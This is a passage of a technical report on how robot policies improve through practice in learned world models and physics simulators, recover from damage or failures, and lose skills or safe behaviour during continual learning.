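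| RECAP, applied to π0.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the 85% for bricks means 17 successes, which would fit a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Still, RISE led on all three tasks, and RECAP had the same starting policy and the same real data. Another 50,000 training steps did not help RECAP, which stayed between 30% and 50% on the bricks.

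The gain depended on imagined situations as well as imagined movements. In separate brick-sorting tests, a policy trained without either succeeded 35% of the time. Trying new movements from recorded situations raised this to 40%, and continuing from the predicted situations raised it to 70%. The full method scored 85% on the same task in the main comparison, so gaps of ten or fifteen points between these runs may mean little.

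RISE needed a lot of real data too. For brick sorting alone, the team collected 3,063 demonstrations and 610 policy rollouts. They also kept mixing real data into the practice. When real data made up only 10% of the training data, success fell to 5%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Of the four mixtures they tried, 60% real data worked best. Both parts of the world model stayed frozen while the policy trained, so RISE does not complete the practice loop.

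### WMPO: imagining the whole attempt

WMPO, the method of Zhu, Yan and colleagues, runs each imagined attempt to its end. Its world model repeatedly predicts the next eight frames from four frames and eight movements. A learned success detector then checks the video in short clips. If any clip looks enough like a finished task, the attempt counts as a success.

The policy makes several imagined attempts from exactly the same starting images, which is hard to arrange with real objects. Training compares them with one another. The advantage of an attempt is

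A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes movements from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so WMPO discards the group and generates another.

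WMPO therefore doesn't need a value function, but its predictions have to stay accurate until the end of the task and include failures. A model trained only on successful demonstrations has little basis for predicting what happens when a part jams, so WMPO also trains its model on real rollouts by the policy, including failed ones.

On four tasks in a physics simulator, used in place of the real world, the starting policy succeeded 33.6% of the time on average. WMPO raised this to 47.1% with 128 rollouts per task in that simulator, and to 57.6% with 1,280. The best competing method, DPO, which learns from pairs of successful and failed rollouts, reached 37.3% and 42.4% with the same data.

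The policy also learned a recovery that the demonstrations did not show. When a square part hit the stick it was supposed to fit over, the starting policy kept pushing until time ran out. The new policy lifted the part, lined it up again and completed the task. The policy has many more chances to discover such a recovery in imagined practice than in real work.

The evidence from a real robot is weaker. Zhu, Yan and colleagues tested one task, fitting a square part over a stick with 5 mm of clearance. Over 30 attempts each, the starting policy succeeded 53% of the time, DPO 60% and WMPO 70%. WMPO had only three more successes than DPO and five more than the starting policy, so chance could explain either difference.

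### Retraining the world model as the policy changes

As a policy improves, it starts to make movements that are rare in the old recordings, so the world model has little data for predicting their results. In 2026, several groups responded by updating the policy and the world model alternately.

Guo and colleagues did this with a single arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped marks off a whiteboard, scooped snacks into a bowl and drew circles. In each of two rounds, the arm made 50 real attempts at each kind of task. The team retrained the world model on these attempts and generated 500 imagined rollouts per task. They used a vision-language model to judge which rollouts succeeded, then trained the policy to imitate both the real and the imagined successes. When the real arm failed to pick up a scoop, for example, the team could start the world model from the same first image and look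 for an imagined attempt that succeeded.

After two rounds, the success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. Practice on imagined rollouts in the model accounted for 11.6 of those points, which leaves about 28 for imitating real successes.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained the world model only once, after a first stage of practice. They tested their method, WoVR, on two real arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task. On the more precise arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the arm with noisier position readings, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. Imagined practice helped on both arms, but the second still failed most attempts.

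*PlayWorld* uses the same idea. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), it trains its world model on robots' unsupervised play, and reinforcement learning in that model then improves performance on real robots.

### How small prediction errors add up

If a world model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. For 100 steps, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

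A real model can do worse than this, because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction. After one mistake, that input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A real model can also do better, because many errors are harmless. For example, a misplaced shadow does not change whether a charger fits into its slot.

A result known as the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort the score of a policy. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. Let ε be the largest error in any one-step prediction, measured by total variation, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any outcome. If the model gives a grip a 95% chance of holding and the true chance is 94%, the error is 0.01. If the model also predicts rewards correctly, then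 for any policy

|V_real − V_model| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)².

The formula multiplies three quantities. At each step, at most a share ε of the probability goes to the wrong outcome. A wrong outcome can lose the robot at most all the reward still to come, which is γR/(1 − γ). With discounting, this can happen over the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a policy can score at most 100. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 9.9, so the model's score for a policy is within about 10 points of its real score. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 99, which is too close to the maximum score to be useful. The square in the formula is one reason to keep imagined rollouts short. Some methods limit them to fewer than about ten steps (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*).

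This bound is too pessimistic, because it treats a rollout that has already gone wrong as if it could go wrong again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of how much probability the model and reality still share. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, the same calculation that gave 0.37 above. With R = 1 and correct rewards, their bound is

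|V_real − V_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For the two values of ε above, the bound is about 9 and about 50. It cannot be improved without further assumptions, because an error of exactly this size is possible. For example, if the robot really earns 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of getting permanently stuck and earning nothing more, the real value is 100 and the predicted value is about 50.

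Both bounds limit the error in the model's score for a given policy. If the robot picks the policy that scores best in the model, it can do worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may score the best policy too low by the full amount and the chosen policy too high by the same amount. With ε = 0.01, even the better bound of 50 allows a loss of 100, so it does not rule out the worst possible choice.

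Engineers cannot easily check ε for a real robot either, because it is the largest error over every possible situation and movement. Luo and colleagues give another version of the bound that uses the average error on recorded data and adds a term that grows as the new policy moves away from the one that made the recordings. A world model can therefore be accurate on every recording the robot has and still mislead a policy that has changed a lot since those recordings were made.

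### Why training finds the model's errors

Average accuracy also understates the problem because training favors the movements with the highest predicted scores, and some of those scores are high because the model is wrong.

In an invented example, a robot can grip a charger in 100 ways, each of which works half the time. Its world model's estimates of these success rates are right on average, but a typical error is 10 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will usually be around 75%. If the policy switches to that grip, its success rate in simulation rises by about 25 points, while its real success rate stays at 50%. If some grips are worse than others, the policy may even switch to a worse one.

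Jiang and colleagues saw a similar gap emerge during training, in experiments where the LIBERO simulator stood in for the real world. The policy's success rate in the world model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind, so tracking only the imagined success rate would have overestimated progress. The two measures agreed better after the team retrained the world model on rollouts from the newer policy.

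Training can exploit errors in the scoring model in the same way, even if every predicted image is perfect.

### Limiting the damage

RISE keeps its imagined rollouts short, which leaves less time for errors to build up. WoVR uses longer rollouts but starts some of them shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model does not have to predict the uneventful part first. Without these later starts, average success on two sets of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

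Short rollouts usually end before the task does, so the robot needs a way to score unfinished work. Zhu, Yan and colleagues designed WMPO to simulate complete attempts because they consider rewards for short predictions hard to define and easy to exploit. RISE uses a value function to provide those rewards and did well on real tasks, but Yang and colleagues did not compare it with WMPO, so their results do not show which approach is better.

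A second remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the recordings still give some evidence of the model's accuracy. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes this together with short rollouts. However, this makes the policy less likely to find a new solution. WMPO leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, partly to encourage new behavior.

Engineers can also train several world models on the same data and compare their predictions. The policy then practises with a reduced reward,

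reward used = predicted reward − λ × (disagreement between the models),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If five models all put the success of a grip near 90%, the penalty is small. If their estimates range from 30% to 90%, it is large, and the policy has less reason to use that grip. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can happen if none of the recordings shows the grip slipping. It is also expensive with large video models. The first stage of training for RISE's video model took about seven days on 16 high-end processors, and Yang and colleagues leave the use of uncertainty to future work.

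Another check takes less computation because it needs only one model. *ReCal-VLA* (2026) describes MERL, a method that replays recorded movements in the world model and measures the errors in the predicted images and progress. Larger errors reduce the weight of the imagined data in training. *ReCal-VLA*'s own method selects, for each task, whether some of the rollouts come from the world model or the environment.

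Fresh real data corrects the model directly, but it matters which policy produced the data. Jiang and colleagues first trained a world model on 1,500 rollouts by the starting policy, and practice in that model gave an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more rollouts by the same policy raised the rate only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. A robot that practises in simulation therefore still has to collect real data from time to time, using its current policy.

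### How well do imagined and real results agree?

Guo and colleagues measured the agreement on 50 recorded clips of their robot arm handling objects. They replayed the recorded movements in the world model and compared each predicted outcome with the real one. The arm had succeeded in 30 of the clips and failed in the other 20.

| Data used to adapt the model to the tasks | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted correctly |
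|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 9 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts | 26 of 30 | 19 of 20 |

The first model predicted success far too often. In 11 of its 39 predicted successes (28%), the arm had really failed. A policy that imitated these would have learned many movements that don't work. The second model predicted 27 successes, of which one was false. It missed four real successes, compared with two for the first model, but missing a success does much less harm when the policy imitates only the successes.

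Realistic video is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their video model without the batches that contained many movements for the same task. By one standard measure of realism, this version produced slightly better video than the full model. But it followed the robot's movements less accurately, and the policy that practised in it sorted bricks successfully 40% of the time, compared with 70% after practice in the full model. *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to WoVR, accordingly tests a world model's reliability in evaluating policies separately from its video quality.

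Guo and colleagues replayed five-second clips of movements that the arm had already made. A policy in training makes new movements over longer periods and shifts towards those that the model rates highest. One false success in 27 is therefore probably close to the best case for such a policy, and the share of false successes is likely to grow the longer the policy trains without new real data.

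## Can a robot reproduce a failure or damage in simulation and learn from it there?

Unlike a learned world model, a physics simulator doesn't need recordings of every movement a robot might try, but it needs a correct description of the robot and its surroundings. A simulator of a six-legged robot becomes misleading when the real robot loses a leg, and practice on a simulated drawer may not help if the real one faces a different direction.

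After damage, a robot can correct the description of its body, or it can keep the old simulator and use a few real trials to find out which of its predictions still hold. After a failed task, it can rebuild the scene of the failure in simulation and practise there.

### Working out what has changed in the body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and could sense their angles and the tilt of its main body.

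The robot made a random movement and recorded the sensor readings. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have produced similar readings. Because different bodies can produce similar readings, the program looked for a new movement for which the 15 bodies' predicted readings differed most, and the robot made that movement next. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate simulated body to find a way to move forward, without further trials on the real robot.

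The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, starting from its old body model and adjusting the sizes of the limbs. It worked out that one leg was shorter, and the program found a new gait that moved the robot forward again. Over 30 runs, movements chosen because the candidate body models predicted different results for them produced more accurate models than the same number of random movements.

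Models whose predictions disagreed more also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.43 across the runs. This gives some support to the penalty on disagreement between world models, but with a correlation of this size, the predictions still agree in many cases where they are wrong. The method was also limited because the program could only resize limbs after the damage, so it could represent a shortened leg but not a jammed joint.

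### Searching a map of gaits made in advance

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a damaged six-legged robot search a large collection of gaits for one that still worked, without diagnosing what had broken.

A program built this collection, or map, before the robot went to work. It sorted gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait for six legs. The program began with random gaits, each defined by 36 numbers, and stored the fastest of each kind. It then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed the copy at random and simulated the result. A new gait replaced the stored gait of the same kind if it was faster.

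The program simulated 40 million gaits over about two weeks on one computer and kept roughly 13,000 of them in the map. Many were slower than the best, but some hardly used a particular leg, which is what a robot needs when it loses that leg. The program needs to build the map only once for each robot design.

When the robot senses a drop in speed, it starts by assuming that the simulated speeds are right. It tries the gait with the highest one and measures its real speed with a depth camera. The measurement then changes the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, of gait y, the prediction for any other gait x is

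predicted(x) = simulated(x) + k(x, y) × [measured(y) − simulated(y)],

if we ignore measurement noise. Here k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 1 for the same kind down to almost 0 for very different kinds. After several trials, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the measured differences in much the same way.

Suppose the first gait should reach 0.40 m/s but manages only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.30. The predicted speed of a similar gait, with k = 0.8, then drops from its simulated value of 0.38 to 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14. A very different gait, with k = 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.35, drops only to 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. One bad trial therefore lowers the predicted speeds of similar gaits the most, and the robot tries a different kind of gait next.

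For each new trial, the robot adds a bonus for uncertainty to each gait's predicted speed and tries the gait with the highest total, so it sometimes tests a gait it has little evidence about. It stops when a gait's measured speed is more than 90% of the highest predicted speed in the map. For example, it stops after the second trial if that gait reaches 0.30 m/s and the highest prediction is 0.32 m/s. This threshold falls as trials lower the predictions, so a badly damaged robot doesn't keep searching for a speed it can no longer reach.

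Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
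| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the walking robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to recover. The middle 90% of runs took 3 to 16 trials and 24 to 134 seconds. A robot arm with eight joints also recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials. On the walking robot, a standard search through the 36 numbers without the map did not find working gaits.

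The search can only find gaits already in the map, and each of those was the fastest of its kind for an intact robot. If a damaged robot needs a gait that an intact one would never use, the map may not contain it. The robot may also stop searching too early, because the stopping rule compares the measured speed with predictions, not with the best speed the damaged body could reach.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method, Reset-free Trial and Error, which also prepares a map in simulation but lets the robot continue its task between trials, so nobody has to carry it back to a starting point.

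Other walking robots adapt without a search. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a method called RMA, in which a teacher policy learns in simulation with access to facts such as friction and terrain. A student policy then learns to work without those facts, using only the recent history of the robot's joint angles and body motion. On a real robot, the student can adjust its steps to a new surface immediately. The robot's software stays the same, though, so this fast-loop adaptation is not lasting self-improvement.

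### F4R: rebuilding the scene of a failure

A robot that drops a cup usually has nothing wrong with its body. To practise in simulation, it needs a copy of the cup, the table and whatever made the task hard. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, describe a method that builds such copies from failed rollouts:

1. **Detect.** A checker written for the task separates successes from failures.
2. **Diagnose.** A program selects the parts of the video with the most change and arranges the frames from two cameras side by side. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, then identifies the earliest visible mistake and the conditions linked to it, such as an object's position or the lighting.
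3. **Rebuild.** A person films the workspace once with a phone, and the robot scans each object with its wrist camera. Software turns the recordings into a realistic scene with solid objects that the simulated arm can grip and push.
4. **Vary.** The program makes many versions of the scene. It changes the conditions named in the diagnosis and mostly leaves the others alone.
5. **Practise.** The policy trains in these scenes, in two stages.
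6. **Redeploy.** The robot goes back to work with the new policy, and any new failures start another round.

The variation in step 4 matters because a policy can adapt too closely to a single scene. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* reports that a policy trained in one simulated scene performed well there but poorly in new scenes, and that adding more scenes helped.

In the first stage of practice, software adapts 22 to 28 successful real rollouts per task to the new arrangements and tests the adapted movements in simulation. The policy, π0.5, imitates the roughly 400 per task that work, along with the original real demonstrations. In the second stage, the policy practises by reinforcement learning in 256 simulated scenes at once and is rewarded only for completing the task. It also keeps imitating the real demonstrations to limit forgetting.

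Yu and colleagues tested F4R on one robot arm with four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, setting a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, and putting a block in a drawer and closing it. They turned the objects by at most 30 degrees in familiar conditions, as in the original demonstrations, and by 30 to 60 degrees in unfamiliar ones.

The researchers compared F4R with two other ways of improving the same starting policy. In targeted demonstration, people diagnosed the failures and spent an hour per task recording corrections on the real robot. The other method, RLinf-Co, used the same simulator and training settings as F4R but varied the scenes broadly, without diagnosing the failures.

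| Method | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| Targeted demonstration | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| RLinf-Co | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90.0% |

Each percentage comes from 80 real attempts. In familiar conditions, F4R had only two more successes than targeted demonstration, which could easily be chance. In unfamiliar conditions, it had 15 more, which is unlikely to be chance. Its lead of ten successes over RLinf-Co is less certain, especially since all the training used a single random seed and another seed might have given a different result.

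"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the starting policy. F4R had practised in scenes built around these failures, so the 90% figure shows how well it repairs known weaknesses. It is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with a new problem.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, imitation, which brought success in unfamiliar conditions to 83.75%. Reinforcement learning then added about six percentage points. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reached only 32.5%, because the starting policy rarely succeeded in the hard scenes and so received few rewards to learn from.

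Success at stacking bowls rose with further rounds, from 30% to 80%, 90% and then 95%. In another test, success with the cup and coaster fell from 60% to 50% after one update, then rose to 90% after the next.

F4R also needs much less hardware than Collective Experience Learning, which sometimes made small fleets perform worse. F4R starts with about two dozen real successes on one arm and generates varied examples from them in simulation.

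### What a round of F4R costs

Yu and colleagues gave each method one hour per task to prepare its data. They itemised the costs in time, not money:

| Item | Targeted demonstration | F4R, first round | F4R, later round with the same workspace and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recording corrections | 60 min | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilding the workspace | 0 | 25–30 min | 0 |
| Rebuilding an object | 0 | 5–10 min | 0 |
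| Collecting simulated rollouts | 0 | 10 min | 10 min |
| Training | 15 h | 10–14 h | 10–14 h |

The rest of F4R's first hour goes to assembling and checking the parts. A person films for three to five minutes and does some light checking during the reconstruction. Later rounds need neither unless the workspace changes, so the method saves more human work with each failure the robot repairs in the same place.

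Giving the methods equal preparation time does not make their total use of resources equal, because training takes more than ten times as long as preparation. Training ran on four data-center processors, and F4R and RLinf-Co used two more for the simulator. Someone also stayed near the real robot to stop it in an emergency.

### Does the rebuilt scene contain the real problem?

If the diagnosis of a failure is wrong, the robot would practise in the wrong scene and work on the wrong weakness. In 80 failed rollouts, the diagnosis matched human labels for both the failed step and its cause in 69 cases on the first attempt and in 74 within two attempts. The six remaining errors involved small changes in camera angle or lighting. On a public set of robot failures, with no adaptation to the tasks, the best of several models identified the cause only 65% of the time.

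F4R therefore also runs the starting policy in the rebuilt scene and accepts the scene only if the policy succeeds in at most 70% of attempts. Otherwise it repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction, and after three rejections it uses broad variation instead. This check rejects scenes that are too easy, but it can still accept one that is hard for the wrong reason, for example because the simulated cup is more slippery than the real one.

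The team's own comparison suggests that this is a real risk. They trained policies for eight tasks with three different amounts of demonstration data, then tested each policy in 20 real and 100 simulated attempts. These are the results for the policy with the most data on each task:

| Task | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a block in a drawer | 100% | 95% |
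| Putting fruit in a basket | 100% | 77% |
| Setting a cup on a coaster | 95% | 76% |
| Stacking bowls | 80% | 51% |
| Putting a cup in a bowl | 100% | 62% |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 26% |
| Hanging a cup on a rack | 80% | 20% |
| Inserting a cylinder into a board | 20% | 10% |

Across all 24 policies, the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.76, so the simulator was fairly good at separating strong policies from weak ones. It underestimated success for 19 of the 24, whereas learned world models tend to overestimate it. Underestimating is the safer error when engineers decide whether to release a policy, but it makes the 70% check less reliable. The policy that always put the cup in the bowl on the real robot did so only 62% of the time in simulation, so F4R's check would have wrongly accepted that scene as a copy of a real failure.

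The simulator can also rank policies wrongly, which could lead an engineer to keep the worse one. With 50 demonstrations instead of 30, the bowl-stacking policy's real success rate rose from 50% to 80%, but its simulated success rate fell from 78% to 51%.

F4R's main results come from the four tasks at the top of the table. Averaged over the three amounts of data, real and simulated success rates differed by 12 percentage points on those tasks and by 28 points on the other four. F4R might therefore do less well at hanging cups or stacking blocks than its main results suggest.

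### Should robots practise in simulation or on hardware?

Researchers and companies disagree about where most practice should happen. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder argues that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable and that people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder predicts that the winning approach will rebuild real tasks in traditional physics simulators.

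F4R's results fit that order of training, since reinforcement learning was nearly useless until imitation had given the policy some successes to build on. The results give less support to the idea that reinforcement learning will supply most of the reliability, because it added only a few points. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) also describe current reinforcement learning in simulators as brittle and needing a lot of engineering for each task, which is a problem for a robot that has to repair its own failures.

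World Labs, which sells simulation technology, argues that a simulator can repeat a difficult moment thousands of times without anyone resetting the table, and can measure contacts and forces that a real robot cannot easily sense. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports policies trained entirely in rebuilt simulations that then worked on real robots. Five of them ran for an hour each without human help. Two handled cables, one moved test tubes, and two picked single markers or pencils out of a pile.

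The cable tasks are the most striking result, because cables bend and stay in contact with other objects, and developers have not yet tested F4R on soft objects. But the company does not report the number of attempts. At one attempt a minute, an hour without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. Real data also gave the policies some indirect help, because the company records demonstrations of a task to rebuild it.

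World Labs argues that a simulator is adequate if it leads to the same decisions as real trials, even if it does not reproduce their success rates exactly. Among policies that pass a cube from one robot arm to another, those that performed better in 2,000 simulated trials also performed better in 100 real ones. But a rigid cube is fairly easy to simulate, and the bowl-stacking results show that simulated and real rankings do not always match.

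The robot maker Humanoid prefers to train on real robots. Its *KinetIQ Ascend* argues that grippers, objects and the contact between them are hard to simulate accurately across many workplaces, while a policy that practises on the real robot learns the actual physics. Humanoid also wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites, where supervisors' interventions can serve as rewards. A robot there may already get a lot of real practice by repeating one task thousands of times a day.

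The F4R comparison supports the point about contact. Simulation matched reality best when the arm put a block in a drawer and worst when it had to hang a cup on a rack. Small errors can matter too. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested simulation-trained policies on a table 6 mm higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and made a safety stop in 53.3%. With a gripper that gives way on contact, and no change to the training, it lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and made a safety stop in 16.7%. So changing the robot's hardware can close some of the gap between simulation and reality without a more accurate simulator.

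Humanoid reports success rates of 98% and 99% on two tasks on real hardware. The company also relies heavily on simulation to develop its methods, and it reports that reward rises similarly in simulation and on the real robot. Its simulated policies reach 100% success, and it takes the similar reward curves as strong evidence that policies on the real robot will too. That is a large extrapolation, because the last few failures may come from rare kinds of contact that the simulator reproduces badly.

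These results don't show which method would do better on the same task. Yu and colleagues compared simulated practice with human demonstrations, not with reinforcement learning on a real robot, and the two companies report on different tasks. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) explore a third option, practice in a learned world model, partly because simulators don't fully match reality.

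The evidence favors simulation for some tasks and practice on the real robot for others. Walking suits simulation well. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and moved it unchanged to a real robot, but adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Placing rigid objects and closing drawers also seem to suit simulation, particularly when the failure is too rare or too dangerous to repeat on purpose. For hanging, stacking and tight insertion, practice on the real robot seems a more reliable guide to what will work, provided that a failed attempt does little harm. Which approach is better for cables will remain unclear until someone publishes failure rates.

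Humanoid's training system can collect rollouts from real robots and simulators in the same run, so an owner may not have to choose between the two. The company plans to explore that combination further.

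## How can further learning make a robot worse?

Practice in simulation or on hardware updates the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The robot's skills share these parameters, so teaching a packing robot to handle a new charger can make it worse at closing boxes. Even if an update leaves every skill intact, it can make the robot less safe or leave its failure alarms wrongly set.

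### Forgetting

Training changes the robot's policy to lower its error on the training data. If that data covers only a new task, nothing prevents those changes from damaging older skills.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured this damage in two VLAs, π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Each model learned ten simulated LIBERO tasks one after another by imitation and was retested on the earlier tasks after each new one. When training used only the newest task's data, π0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points from when it first learned them, and GR00T's fell by 75.

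The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some old data into the new training. With 1,000 recorded steps from each earlier task, about a fifth of the original data, π0 lost nothing and GR00T lost less than one point. With 100 steps per task, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With ten steps per task, all the policies forgot most of what they had learned. RISE's real data and F4R's original demonstrations serve the same purpose when the robot practices in simulation.

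Replay requires the owner to keep old recordings. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for old tasks:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)².

Here wᵢ is a parameter, wᵢ,old is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance. It is large if a small change in the parameter would strongly change how likely the policy is to make its old movements. The penalty for changing a parameter with F = 10 is 100 times the penalty for making the same change to one with F = 0.1. In the LIBERO experiment, EWC barely helped. π0 lost 61 points with EWC and 70 without it, while GR00T lost 77 with it and 75 without.

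Engineers can also freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on module. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a table of parameters W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With B 8 columns wide and A 8 rows high, training adjusts only 16,000. If the owner keeps the module separate, removing it restores the old policy. Nguyen and colleagues note that methods for robots at work increasingly use such small, reversible modules.

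### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) combined LoRA with reinforcement learning. A VLA learned sets of LIBERO tasks in sequence, using rewards from its own attempts instead of demonstrations. Its success rate on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point, and within the set of long tasks it rose slightly. Its success rate on tasks it had never practised rose by 3 to 6 points.

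The table shows average success over all the practised tasks. Every method used LoRA.

| Simulated tasks | Before learning | No further protection | With replay | With EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 56.9% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 66.1% |
| Varied objects | 55.6% | 93.2% | 88.8% | 82.6% |
| Long tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 86.6% |

EWC made learning worse here because it restricted changes that would have helped. Hu and colleagues also tried a separate module for each task. This prevented forgetting completely, but practice on one task then did not help with the others.

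A likely reason for the small losses is that reinforcement learning of this kind mainly changes how often the policy makes movements it already tries, whereas imitation can pull it towards movements it would rarely make. But the comparison with the 70-point loss under imitation doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Hu and colleagues' policy already succeeded in more than half of its attempts before this training and so had less to learn. They also found that forgetting increased considerably if they removed any one of three ingredients: the large pretrained model, LoRA, or learning from the policy's own current attempts.

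*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. Continued reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting in the vision-language models it tested, though these models do not control robots. For a working robot, LoRA and reinforcement learning look like a good starting point, but the robot results come from simulators that supplied correct rewards. Keeping some old data for replay takes few resources and could guard against forgetting.

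### Temporary dips and useful forgetting

A policy can keep much of what it needs for a task even when its success rate on that task falls. In the imitation experiments with π0 and GR00T, a few training steps on an old task restored performance that had seemed lost.

Engineers can tell the two cases apart by briefly retraining a copy of the policy on the old task and comparing its recovery time with the original learning time. Quick recovery points to a temporary dip. The next update can also reverse a dip, as it did on F4R's cup-and-coaster task. Even a short dip matters if the robot is handling customers' goods at the time.

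Nguyen and colleagues point out that some forgetting is also necessary when conditions keep changing. If a technician permanently moves a robot's camera, the old recordings still pair images from the old position with movements that were right for those images. Replaying too many of them would train the robot to keep aiming as if the camera had not moved. A strong penalty on changing parameters could have the same effect.

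If the change is temporary, the robot will need the old skill again. A walking robot that learns to limp on a damaged leg should still be able to walk normally after a repair. The owner could label each recording with the state of the hardware, so that replay uses only recordings that still apply. The owner could also keep the earlier policy for when the old conditions return.

### Keeping a skill but losing safe behaviour

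After an update, a robot can still complete its tasks but stop avoiding something it used to avoid. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an early example in the video game Pong. A learning program mastered the game, but as training continued, the probability that it would try a forbidden move kept varying, at times reaching 0.3. The rate of these attempts fell only when the researchers switched learning off. One plausible reason is that once a program avoids a move, it gets few new examples of why the move is bad.

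Preserving a robot's skill as it learns does not necessarily keep it safe. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this on three simulated robots. A two-legged runner and a four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. An arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug.

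The forgetting score below is the drop in performance when a task returned, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning it. The safety cost is the number of steps above the speed limit for the first two robots and the sum of the mug's tilt in degrees for the arm. It can therefore be compared only within one robot.

| Simulated robot | Training | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
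| Two-legged runner | Task reward only | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Two-legged runner | With EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Two-legged runner | With EWC and a safety penalty | 0.180 | 393 |
| Four-legged robot | Task reward only | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Four-legged robot | With EWC | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Four-legged robot | With EWC and a safety penalty | 0.051 | 312 |
| Arm | Task reward only | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| Arm | With EWC | 0.366 | 130,253 |
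| Arm | With EWC and a safety penalty | 0.070 | 25,014 |

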